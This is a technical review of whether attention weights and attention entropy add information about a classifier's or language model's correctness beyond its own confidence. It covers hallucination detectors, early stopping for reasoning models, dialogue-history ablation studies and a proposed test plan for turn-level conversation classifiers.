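The classifier is right on 84 per cent of the focused turns and 66 per cent of the diffuse ones. Attention alone has an AUROC of 0.62, so it predicts whether a label is correct better than chance. Confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.70, and adding attention leaves it at 0.70. At either level of confidence, the classifier is equally accurate on focused and diffuse turns, so focused turns do better overall only because most of them have high confidence.

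With slightly different numbers, attention does add information. Suppose that 16 of the 20 focused turns at a confidence of 0.6 are correct (80 per cent), as are 44 of the 80 diffuse ones (55 per cent). Calibration is still perfect, since 60 of these 100 labels are correct. The overall shares of correct labels barely change, to 88 and 62 per cent, but combining attention with confidence now raises the AUROC to 0.73. A researcher who compared only the overall accuracy of focused and diffuse turns could not tell the two cases apart.

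Log-loss measures the added information more finely. For each prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which here is whether the label was right. In the second case, a forecaster who knew only the confidence would give a 0.6 probability that the label was right for each of the 100 less confident turns, with an average log-loss of 0.673. A forecaster who also knew the attention would give 0.80 or 0.55, with an average of 0.651. Over all 200 turns, attention lowers the log-loss by about 0.011 nats per prediction.

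### A signal that differs from confidence

Attention entropy is only weakly related to the entropy of the next-token probabilities. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found a correlation of −0.19 between them on 97,995 tokens written by a reasoning model, so either measure accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in the other. More diffuse attention went slightly with more certain predictions, the reverse of what one might expect. The paper suggests that an uncertain step can depend on a few premises, while a predictable transition can draw on many parts of the text.

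This makes it possible for attention to add something, but a signal can differ from confidence and still be useless. The number of letters in a speaker's surname, for example, is presumably unrelated to the classifier's confidence, but it doesn't help predict whether the label is right. A strong correlation with confidence doesn't settle whether a signal adds information either. In both versions of the invented example, focused attention has a correlation of 0.6 with high confidence, but it adds information in only one. Settling the question requires comparing the signal with correct and incorrect answers, which *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* does not do.

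### An audit of attention over layers

Liang and colleagues did make this comparison, on image classifiers with a design called Attention Residuals. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. With Attention Residuals, the network instead computes attention weights over the outputs of earlier layers and passes on their weighted mixture. The weights therefore describe how the network combines stages of its own processing rather than which parts of the image it used. The researchers normalised the entropy of these weights, which they call routing entropy, and averaged it over the parts of the image. This gave each image a profile of 8 to 23 numbers, one for each layer with more than one earlier output to combine.

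They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of two architectures, two sets of small photographs (with 10 and 100 classes), two forms of Attention Residuals and three random starts. They used another six networks, with a third architecture and only one random start per configuration, in the first check only.

For this check, the researchers divided each network's 10,000 test images into thirds by average routing entropy. Within bins of similar confidence, they compared the accuracy of the lowest and highest thirds and recorded the largest gap. They then shuffled the entropies within the bins 5,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce.

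One network had a gap of 34.5 percentage points, and 3.8 per cent of the shuffles produced one as large. When the researchers trained the same design from two other starts, that share was 48 and 70 per cent. A second network reached 4.9 per cent, but the other two versions of it gave 93 and 75 per cent. In 30 tests, chance alone would produce one or two results below 5 per cent, and none came near 0.17 per cent, the threshold after correcting for the number of tests.

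Binning can also create a false effect. If the focused images in a bin have higher confidence than the diffuse ones, they will be right more often even though attention adds nothing. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each image's exact confidence. Adding the average entropy did not reliably improve the prediction of correctness for any of the 24 networks and worsened it for three. Adding the whole profile helped for one network, but not for the same design trained from the other two starts.

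They also trained a small predictor to estimate whether each label was correct, using the confidence and the profile together. They tested it on images it had not been trained on and compared it with predictors that received no profile or a profile from another image.

| Comparison | Difference in log-loss (thousandths of a nat) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real profile against shuffled profiles | −0.30 | −0.54 to −0.10 |
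| Real profile against confidence alone | +1.28 | +0.45 to +2.36 |

Negative numbers favour the real profile. The predictor did best with no profile at all, so routing entropy did not add useful information here. The real profile did beat the shuffled ones, but shuffling breaks a profile's link to the confidence as well as to the correctness of the label. A real profile can therefore beat a shuffled one merely by repeating information already in the confidence.

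Confidence is only one number taken from the output, so the researchers also gave the predictor the scores for all the classes. Adding the profile to these scores again made the average log-loss slightly worse, by 0.87 thousandths of a nat, but the interval (−0.05 to +2.46) included zero, so this comparison does not settle whether the profile adds anything to the full output.

### How much of a real effect the audit could find

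A predictor can fail to use information that is there, especially when the extra inputs make it harder to train. If $L$ is the log-loss of a trained predictor, the measured improvement is

$$L_{c} - L_{c,R} = I(T; R \mid c) + e_{c} - e_{c,R}$$

The first term on the right is the information that the signal actually adds. The other two are how far the trained predictors without and with the signal fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose attention adds 0.005 nats, but the predictor that uses it falls short by 0.006 nats more than the simpler one. The experiment would then show attention making predictions worse by 0.001 nats.

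Liang and colleagues measured this weakness by simulating correct and incorrect labels that depended on the profiles to a known degree. The strongest effect they simulated was 0.010 nats, about the size of the effect in the second invented case. The predictor recovered 24 to 59 per cent of it, depending on the architecture and the dataset. With an effect of 0.005 nats, it recovered 6 to 32 per cent in three of the four settings and did worse than confidence alone in the fourth. The binned test, at its strict threshold, detected the 0.010-nat effect in 18.5 to 85 per cent of runs.

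The researchers then tried a method that kept the prediction from the full output fixed and learned only a correction to it. In the two settings with 100 classes, it recovered 8 and 23 per cent of the strongest effect. They had decided beforehand that a method that recovered less than 25 per cent on average was too insensitive, so they did not apply it to the real labels.

The audit therefore does not support routing entropy as a confidence signal, but it could have missed an effect large enough to be useful. The networks were also small, and the researchers trained all of them with an extra objective that rewards good calibration. For conversation classifiers, the audit's method is more useful than its result, because weights over turns may contain information that weights over layers do not.

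### Attention to the previous token

Some of the best evidence that attention can add to the model's own probability comes from work on false answers by language models. In an example from *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1 8B answered a question about a portrait of Henry VIII by saying that the king was holding a falcon, when the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One attention head usually put a fairly large weight on the previous token, but this weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

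Their method looks for such heads automatically. In each of the middle layers, it selects the head with the highest average weight on the previous token and uses that weight to compute a confidence for each token of the answer:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1 - \alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$, $a_i$ is the selected head's weight on the previous token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The first token's confidence $c_1$ is its probability $p_1$. The method averages $-\ln c_i$ over the answer for each layer and uses the highest average as the uncertainty.

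With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the value used for models without instruction tuning, attention can have a large effect. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous token has a confidence of 0.8, an attention weight of 0.7 gives a confidence of 0.63, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.24.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the method with others on twelve question-answering, summarisation and translation datasets. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the most uncertain ones. A score of 0 means the method does no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is the best possible score. The table compares the method with perplexity, which depends only on the average log-probability of the tokens.

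| Model | Perplexity | Probabilities and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.370 | 0.413 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.385 | 0.422 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.326 | 0.351 |

The combined score did better for every model and added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The improvement was clear for three models and negligible for Qwen. By AUROC it was smaller, from 0.710 to 0.716 on average. For two instruction-tuned models, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was a stronger baseline than perplexity, and the combined score scored 0.379 against 0.365 for entropy. On CoQA, whose questions come from conversations, the change relative to perplexity ranged from −0.018 to +0.017.

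It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from attention. An earlier score based on attention alone reached only 0.069 on Llama. Restricting it to the generated tokens and the selected heads raised it to 0.144, far below perplexity. When the researchers removed attention from their own formula, its score fell from 0.413 to 0.330. That is also below perplexity, so part of the drop comes from combining the probabilities poorly.

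The formula also penalises long answers. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 1 and the selected head always has a weight of 0.5. A one-token answer then has an uncertainty of 0, but a five-token answer has 0.67. If longer answers are more often wrong, this penalty alone can make the score beat perplexity, even if the differences between attention weights add nothing. The version without attention can't show whether the gain comes from the penalty or from those differences, because setting every $a_i$ to 1 removes both. A better test would use a constant weight below 1, or swap weights between answers of the same length.

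In another experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights with scores from integrated gradients. The average over seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440, so the method doesn't depend specifically on attention weights. The signal may come from how strongly each token depends on the one before it, which both kinds of score could capture. It could also come from a penalty for length, which the replacement might not remove.

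### Passages that contradict themselves

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a much larger gain when they tested an earlier version of this method on questions about passages with internal contradictions. For Qwen-2.5 7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.504 for detecting wrong answers, about chance, while the method with attention had 0.709 and a variant that used the average attention weight over all input tokens had 0.722. Conversations can also contain contradictions, so a signal that works when the output probabilities fail would be valuable.

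The authors attribute the variant's success to measuring how much the model relies on the passage, but the formula suggests another explanation. In a passage of 300 tokens, the average attention weight cannot exceed 1/300, so the term containing attention nearly disappears. Each token after the first then has a confidence of about $\alpha$ times its probability. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the uncertainty is roughly

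$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first term is the average that determines perplexity, and the second depends only on the answer's length. If the program follows the printed formula, the variant's gain over perplexity probably comes mostly from length. The original method did about as well as the variant, so length may explain much of its gain on these passages too.

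Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximise the AUROC on benchmarks they then used for evaluation, which favours their method. With all the datasets combined, the original method's advantage over the average entropy of the output probabilities ranged from zero for Qwen (0.784 for both) to 0.066 for Gemma. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning worked better for questions that exposed gaps in the models' knowledge.

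### Diffuse attention as a reason to keep reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often continue long after they have found the answer. Stopping them once they are confident can save computation, but a confident model may still be wrong. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention entropy as a second condition for stopping.

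Their method pauses whenever the model writes "Wait" and prompts it for a provisional answer. At the first pause, it stops the reasoning if the average probability of the answer's tokens is above 0.95. At later pauses, attention entropy must also be at least 10 per cent lower than at the first, so the method continues the reasoning if attention is still diffuse, however confident the model is. Because it measures this drop within each problem, it doesn't need a fixed entropy threshold for every input.

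The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems. DEER is an earlier method that relies on confidence alone.

| Model | Full reasoning (%) | DEER (%) | Confidence and attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.8 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2 | 60.5 | 62.3 |

The combined method was more accurate than DEER for all four models and produced about as much text. However, most of its 2.6-point advantage for Qwen3-4B comes from one competition with only 30 problems, on which it solved three more than DEER. The method also nudges the model towards its provisional answer if attention has settled but confidence is low, and inserts a prompt to try a different approach if the model seems stuck on an earlier step. Removing the nudge hardly changed accuracy, but the prompts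 to try a different approach improved it, so the gain over DEER cannot be credited to attention entropy alone.

Li and colleagues based the entropy condition on 274 problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved. In more than 70 per cent of them, entropy was over 10 per cent lower when the model first reached the correct answer than it had been a fifth of the way there. The analysis leaves out problems with wrong final answers, so it doesn't show whether attention also becomes focused when the model settles on a mistake. A direct test would be to take all the pauses with confidence above 0.95 and check whether the provisional answers were right more often after a drop in entropy.

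### Detectors trained on attention

Other methods train a detector to find whatever pattern of attention distinguishes right from wrong answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how concentrated each head's attention is as $\ln n - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the head's weights over $n$ tokens and $\ln n$ is the maximum entropy. It averages this measure over the tokens of an answer and trains a logistic regression on the averages from all the heads.

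On three language models, the detector's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 for trivia questions, 0.78 to 0.80 for questions that require several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 for school mathematics. The detector did much better on TruthfulQA than Aiersilan's untrained average over heads, although Aiersilan tested supplied answers rather than the models' own.

Unlike a person looking at the weights, the detector learns how to interpret each head, as does the logistic regression in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. According to van Dijk, concentrated attention reflects the model's confidence, "not necessarily correctness", and he found that extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers. A person who took concentration as a sign of reliability would be misled in those cases, while a detector could learn to treat extreme concentration as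 a sign of error.

The detector's high AUROC doesn't show that attention adds information beyond the output probabilities. On questions requiring several facts, the detector reached 0.78 with Mistral-7B, while perplexity reached 0.55. But the perplexity figure comes from another paper, and perplexity wasn't trained on labelled answers. A fair comparison would use one detector trained on output probabilities and another trained on both output probabilities and attention. On trivia questions, attention within the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, before the model had written any of its answer. This suggests that the detector partly measures how hard a question is, which the output probabilities may also reflect.

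A detector may also work only on the data it was trained on. Van Dijk found that no head was selected as a predictor for all four datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested for this problem on Llama-3.1 8B with Lookback Lens, a detector trained on how each head divides its attention between the prompt and the generated text. Its prediction rejection ratio, averaged over ten datasets, was 0.495 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.166 when it was trained on the other nine. Perplexity, which needs no training, averaged 0.385 on the same ten datasets.

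A classifier with a single attention step over turns has no heads to choose between, so a detector would have to use one list of weights and features such as its entropy, the weight on the current turn and the number of turns. The detector would learn in training whether focused attention counts for or against a label, and this could vary between collections of conversations.

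## Testing the claim on conversations

Most of the studies so far tested attention over words, image regions or layers. In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) measured attention over whole turns and compared it with another measure of importance. Their model predicts when a speaker has finished, which a voice assistant must detect before it replies.

### Attention and gradients over five turns

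TurnGPT is the language model GPT-2, trained further on dialogues in which a special token marks each change of speaker. After each word, the probability of that token is the model's estimate that the turn is over.

Ekstedt and Skantze looked at places where the speaker changed and the model had given the change a probability above 0.2. They added up the attention on each of the last five turns and rescaled the totals to sum to one. On average, the current turn received about 70 per cent of the attention and the four earlier turns shared the other 30 per cent, which they took as a sign that the history was important.

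They then computed integrated gradients at 1,000 such places, using unknown-word tokens as the neutral input. Words in the current turn mostly made positive contributions, raising the probability that the turn was over. The contributions from earlier turns were more negative, so on average the history lowered that probability. The attention weights could not have shown this difference because they are never negative.

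The researchers suggest that the conversation history can show that a speaker has more to say, even when the sentence so far is grammatically complete. In their invented dialogue, one speaker says "yesterday we met in the park" and the other asks "okay when will you meet again". The question could end at "meet", but the first speaker has just described a meeting, so "again" is likely to follow. They say this explanation still needs testing.

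The history can also raise the probability that a turn is over. TurnGPT gave the first speaker's answer, "tomorrow", a much higher probability of ending the turn when the input included the question than when it contained only the answer. A large attention weight on an earlier turn would be compatible with either a higher or a lower probability.

The researchers separately varied the number of earlier turns the model received. It predicted turn changes better with more history, and its performance dropped most when they removed the history altogether. This result is stronger evidence that the model used the history than the 30 per cent of attention that the history received. It is also compatible with the negative contributions, because the history may lower the predicted probability of a turn change even more where the speaker continues, and the gradient analysis did not include those cases.

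### Shuffled and shortened histories

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained models to write the next turn of a dialogue, then altered the conversation history in the test data only. They measured how much each change raised the perplexity of the real next turn. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the turn's words lower probabilities.

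The table gives averages over five runs for a recurrent model with attention and a small transformer. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, Persona Chat contains chats between people playing assigned characters, and MutualFriends contains chats in which two people try to find out which friend they share.

| Dataset and model | Perplexity, history intact | Rise, turns shuffled | Rise, first turn dropped | Rise, last turn dropped | Rise, only last turn kept |
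|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, recurrent | 29.65 | 2.54 | 0.32 | 4.84 | 4.76 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Persona Chat, recurrent | 42.90 | 6.70 | 2.99 | 5.58 | 4.44 |
| Persona Chat, transformer | 40.78 | 1.22 | −0.1 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| MutualFriends, recurrent | 10.60 | 1.24 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 32.13 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 20.11 |

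Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models used far less history than they had available. Both models in the table have attention, so attention does not guarantee that a model makes much use of earlier turns. The transformer was especially insensitive to order. Shuffling the words within every turn raised its perplexity by only 0.15 on DailyDialog.

Removing one turn at a time can be misleading, as the MutualFriends results show. Dropping the first or the last turn had little effect, but dropping everything except the last turn raised the recurrent model's perplexity from about 11 to 43. The model needed the history as a whole, but the information it used may have been in the middle turns, which the researchers did not remove individually, or repeated across several turns.

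A follow-up, *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog, Hierarchical or Non-hierarchical Models?* (2020), tested other dialogue models with similar changes and interpreted greater sensitivity as more effective use of the context. But a model can also do badly on a shuffled dialogue because its training data contained none. Experiments that change both the training and test data can distinguish between these explanations.

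### Altered context in emotion, act and intent classifiers

Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) ran such experiments on classifiers in *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*. Their main model has no attention step. It runs a recurrent network over the whole dialogue in both directions, so it has access to later turns as well as earlier ones. The tasks included identifying emotions in IEMOCAP, four broad dialogue acts in DailyDialog, and what users want in MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues about bookings and travel. The scores are F1 in per cent.

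| Context | Emotion | Act | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue | 61.9 | 79.5 | 96.2 |
| Earlier turns dropped in testing only | 53.9 | 61.0 | 89.6 |
| Earlier turns dropped in training and testing | 57.4 | 73.1 | 93.4 |
| Five turns dropped on each side, testing only | 57.6 | 62.4 | 71.1 |
| Five turns on each side replaced, same labels | 61.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Five turns on each side replaced, different labels | 47.1 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
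| Separate classifier for single turns | 51.1 | 71.2 | 84.6 |

For dialogue acts, removing the earlier turns only during testing lowered the score by 18.5 points. Removing them during training as well lowered it by 6.4 points. Much of the larger drop therefore came from giving the classifier an unfamiliar kind of input.

The intent results show the same problem. With five turns missing on each side, the classifier scored 71.1, well below the 84.6 of a classifier that never had any context, so missing information alone cannot explain the low score. Similarly, the intent score fell from 96.1 to 67.9 when Ghosal and colleagues shuffled only the test dialogues, but to 90.8 when they also shuffled the training dialogues.

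For emotion classification, replacing ten neighbouring turns with unrelated turns from other dialogues barely changed the score when the replacements had the same emotion labels. The score was still 60.0 with 50 turns replaced on each side, but it fell to 33.9 when the replacements had different emotions. The classifier apparently relied on the emotion of the surrounding turns and hardly at all on what the speakers were discussing. A reader who saw a large attention weight on one of these turns could easily conclude, wrongly, that its content had influenced the prediction.

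Speakers in IEMOCAP often express the same emotion several times in a row, so copying the emotion of a nearby turn works well until the emotion changes. The score was only 52.0 on turns where a speaker's emotion had changed since their previous turn. A classifier with attention could focus on the previous turn whether or not the emotion had changed, and would then be right if it had continued and wrong if it hadn't.

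Which part of the history is useful also depends on the task. Leaving out the other speaker's turns lowered the act score from 79.1 to 74.5, probably because an answer depends on the other person's question. Leaving them out raised the emotion score from 61.7 to 63.7.

Good classification does not imply that an explanation identifies the right turns either. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) report that the versions of their safety classifier that were better at detection were not better at identifying the turns that mattered.

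### Why turns are harder to test than words

A film review with one word missing usually still reads as a review, but deleting a turn from a conversation can make the dialogue unnatural. An answer may follow an unrelated remark, or one person may appear to speak twice in a row.

Turns also repeat information. If someone asks "Are you a senior now?" and then "So you're a senior?", either question may be enough to label the "Yeah" that follows as a yes-answer, so deleting just one of them may not change the label.

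Nearness and importance are hard to separate, because the nearest turns usually matter most and often receive the most attention. Jeong and Nyamathi (2026), in *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, classified emotions from past turns only, using a recurrent network without attention. With four emotions, F1 was 64.9 without history, 79.4 with ten earlier turns and 80.6 with thirty. Attention weights that depended only on distance would therefore match much of the benefit of the history and correlate with the effects of deleting turns, even if they could not identify which turn mattered in a particular conversation.

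A nearby turn can also repeat or summarise something from much earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service, in which an assistant promises a full refund from travel insurance. An attribution method applied once to the whole conversation gave the highest score to the preceding turn, which only confirmed the cancellation. The promise depended on an earlier decision about eligibility, which was based on the customer's health reason and insurance record.

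They solve this by applying the method again to each turn it identifies, until it reaches something the user said. This raised the share of original sources it found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent across four language models. However, the reference answers came mostly from other language models, and the task was to explain generated text rather than labels. The source of a piece of information can also differ from the turn a model depends on. If a later turn repeats a customer's reason in full, deleting the original may not change the model's output.

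### Uniform weights and repeated training

None of these studies tests every step from attention weights to confidence in a classifier that applies attention once over turns. A developer could run this test on a network like that of Bothe and colleagues, which labels a turn using that turn and the four before it. Training, tuning and testing should each use different conversations, because turns from the same conversation share speakers and topics.

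The developer starts with Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights check and trains a copy of the network with all five weights fixed at 0.20. The claim gains support if the copy is clearly less accurate than the original, and loses support if it is equally accurate. Even in that case, the learned weights could still signal errors, so the tests of confidence remain worthwhile. The check doubles the amount of training and gives no information about individual predictions.

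Next, the developer trains both versions from about ten random starts. On IEMOCAP, the F1 scores of Ghosal and colleagues' simpler models had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs, so a one-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one version is better. Jeong and Nyamathi used ten starts for each configuration and compared configurations start by start.

The repeated runs also show whether the weights are stable for individual turns. Bothe and colleagues found a stable average over ten runs, but an average can be stable even when the weights in individual conversations change from run to run. Suppose one run gives two earlier turns weights of 0.4 and 0.1 in one conversation and 0.1 and 0.4 in another, while a second run does the reverse. Each position averages 0.25 in both runs, even though the weights differ between runs in both conversations.

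The claim gains support if different runs usually put the highest history weight on the same turn, and do so more often than a shared preference for certain positions would produce. It loses support if they agree no more often than that. Ten runs take ten times the computation of one, which is manageable for a small network if the developer computes the utterance vectors once and reuses them. Weights that agree across runs can still be wrong in every run, and weights that differ may do so because each network relies on different turns. To check for either case, the developer has to measure the effects of deleting turns separately for each run.

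### Deleting and replacing turns

For every test prediction, the developer deletes each earlier turn, one at a time, reruns the classifier and records the signed change in the margin between the predicted label and the next-highest-scoring label. The developer then repeats the test, replacing each turn instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of turns and the order of speakers the same.

A neutral replacement is hard to find. In emotion data, a calm turn is evidence for the label "neutral", and in dialogue-act data, a backchannel makes some next acts more likely than others. It is safer to use several replacements, such as an average utterance vector and randomly chosen turns from other conversations, and check whether they give similar results.

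The claim gains support if the weights predict the size of these effects better than nearness alone, under both deletion and replacement, and if highly weighted turns rarely work against the label. It loses support if nearness predicts the effects equally well, or if many highly weighted turns work against the label. If deletion and replacement give different results, the test is inconclusive.

With four earlier turns, there are only 16 combinations of turns to keep or delete. Running the network on all of them shows when several turns carry the same evidence, and lets the developer average each turn's effect over every combination of the others, as SHAP does for words. The 4,186 utterances in the Switchboard test set would require about 67,000 runs for each trained network, which takes little compute for a network of this size. With 50 earlier turns, the developer could test only single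 turns and selected groups.

Even the full set of combinations of turns includes dialogues unlike any in the training data. Randomly deleting turns during training would add similar dialogues to that data, but it would also produce a different classifier from the one being tested. The test measures what the output depends on and does not show whether the label is right.

### Concentration and errors

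The developer measures concentration with the normalised entropy of the history's rescaled weights and records the current turn's weight separately. The developer has to leave out turns with fewer than two predecessors, because measuring spread requires at least two weights.

Comparisons should also be between turns with similar positions in the conversation and similar word counts, because early turns may be easier to label. Ghosal and colleagues found that scores tended to fall as dialogues went on, even for a classifier that processed each turn alone.

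If focused attention still goes with higher predicted probabilities after these adjustments, the result supports the claim. If the relation disappears, or depends only on the current turn's weight, the result counts against it. This step takes almost no extra work because the developer already has the weights. However, it does not test whether the labels are correct, and a recurrent network may have mixed information from different turns before the attention step.

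For error detection, the developer computes the AUROC of the history's entropy and compares it with that of the predicted probability. The developer should decide in advance that low entropy will count as a sign of a correct label, because reversing the score afterwards would turn an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. An AUROC clearly above 0.5, including among turns with the same act, supports the claim. An AUROC near 0.5 counts against it, as does one that is above 0.5 only when easy and difficult acts are mixed.

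An accuracy of 76 per cent leaves about 1,000 errors in the Switchboard test set, but they come from only 19 conversations. To estimate the uncertainty, the developer should resample whole conversations rather than single turns. Setting aside more conversations for testing would make the estimate more precise but leave fewer for training.

Some of the errors may be disputes about the label. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026), four people relabelled emotions and agreed strongly in only 35 per cent of cases. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.80 for real errors, but in 30 per cent of the counted errors the classifier's label is as reasonable as the official one and entropy has the same distribution as for correct labels. The measured AUROC is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71.

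Human doubt also varies with the kind of turn. López Cortez and Jacobs (2023), in *Incorporating Annotator Uncertainty into Representations of Discourse Relations*, asked students to label how parts of Switchboard conversations were related, for example as a question and its answer. The students were more confident when the two parts came from different speakers. If attention is also more concentrated when the classifier labels a turn that answers the other speaker, entropy could predict errors only because it is lower on turns that people find easy to label. Having several people relabel a sample would help to separate these effects, but it is slow and expensive. Even then, an AUROC above 0.5 would not show that attention provides any information beyond the predicted probability.

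### Held-out conversations and a second kind of conversation

To test whether the attention measures add information, the developer fits two small predictors of whether a label is correct. One uses the scores for all the classes, the length of the turn and its position. The other uses the same inputs plus the attention measures. The developer fits both on the tuning conversations and compares their log-loss on the test conversations.

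The procedure supports the claim most strongly if adding the attention weights lowers log-loss by more than chance variation between conversations would. A lack of improvement counts against the claim only if the same method can detect a simulated effect large enough to be useful. The developer should also average the class probabilities from the ten training runs and use the averages in place of one network's scores. If the attention weights add nothing to these averages, a developer who can run ten networks has no reason to use the weights as a confidence signal.

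The main requirement is labelled conversations that the developer has not used for training or tuning. An improvement would justify using attention as a warning signal, but it would not show that the weights explain the labels. Attention may vary with something else that makes errors likely, such as a difficult topic.

Finally, the developer repeats the tests on a different kind of conversation, such as customer-service chats. If the two collections use the same labels, the developer should test the original classifier and predictors on the new conversations without changing them. Retraining the classifier on the new conversations instead tests whether this design generally produces useful weights.

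The claim is stronger if focused attention goes with correct labels in both collections and still adds information with the original settings. If it goes with correct labels in one collection and wrong labels in the other, focused attention has no general meaning for this design. This could happen, because the other speaker's turns helped Ghosal and colleagues' classifier with acts and hurt it with emotions. People must label the new conversations, which may cost more than all the computation in the earlier steps. Even if the claim holds for two kinds of conversation, it may not hold for a third.
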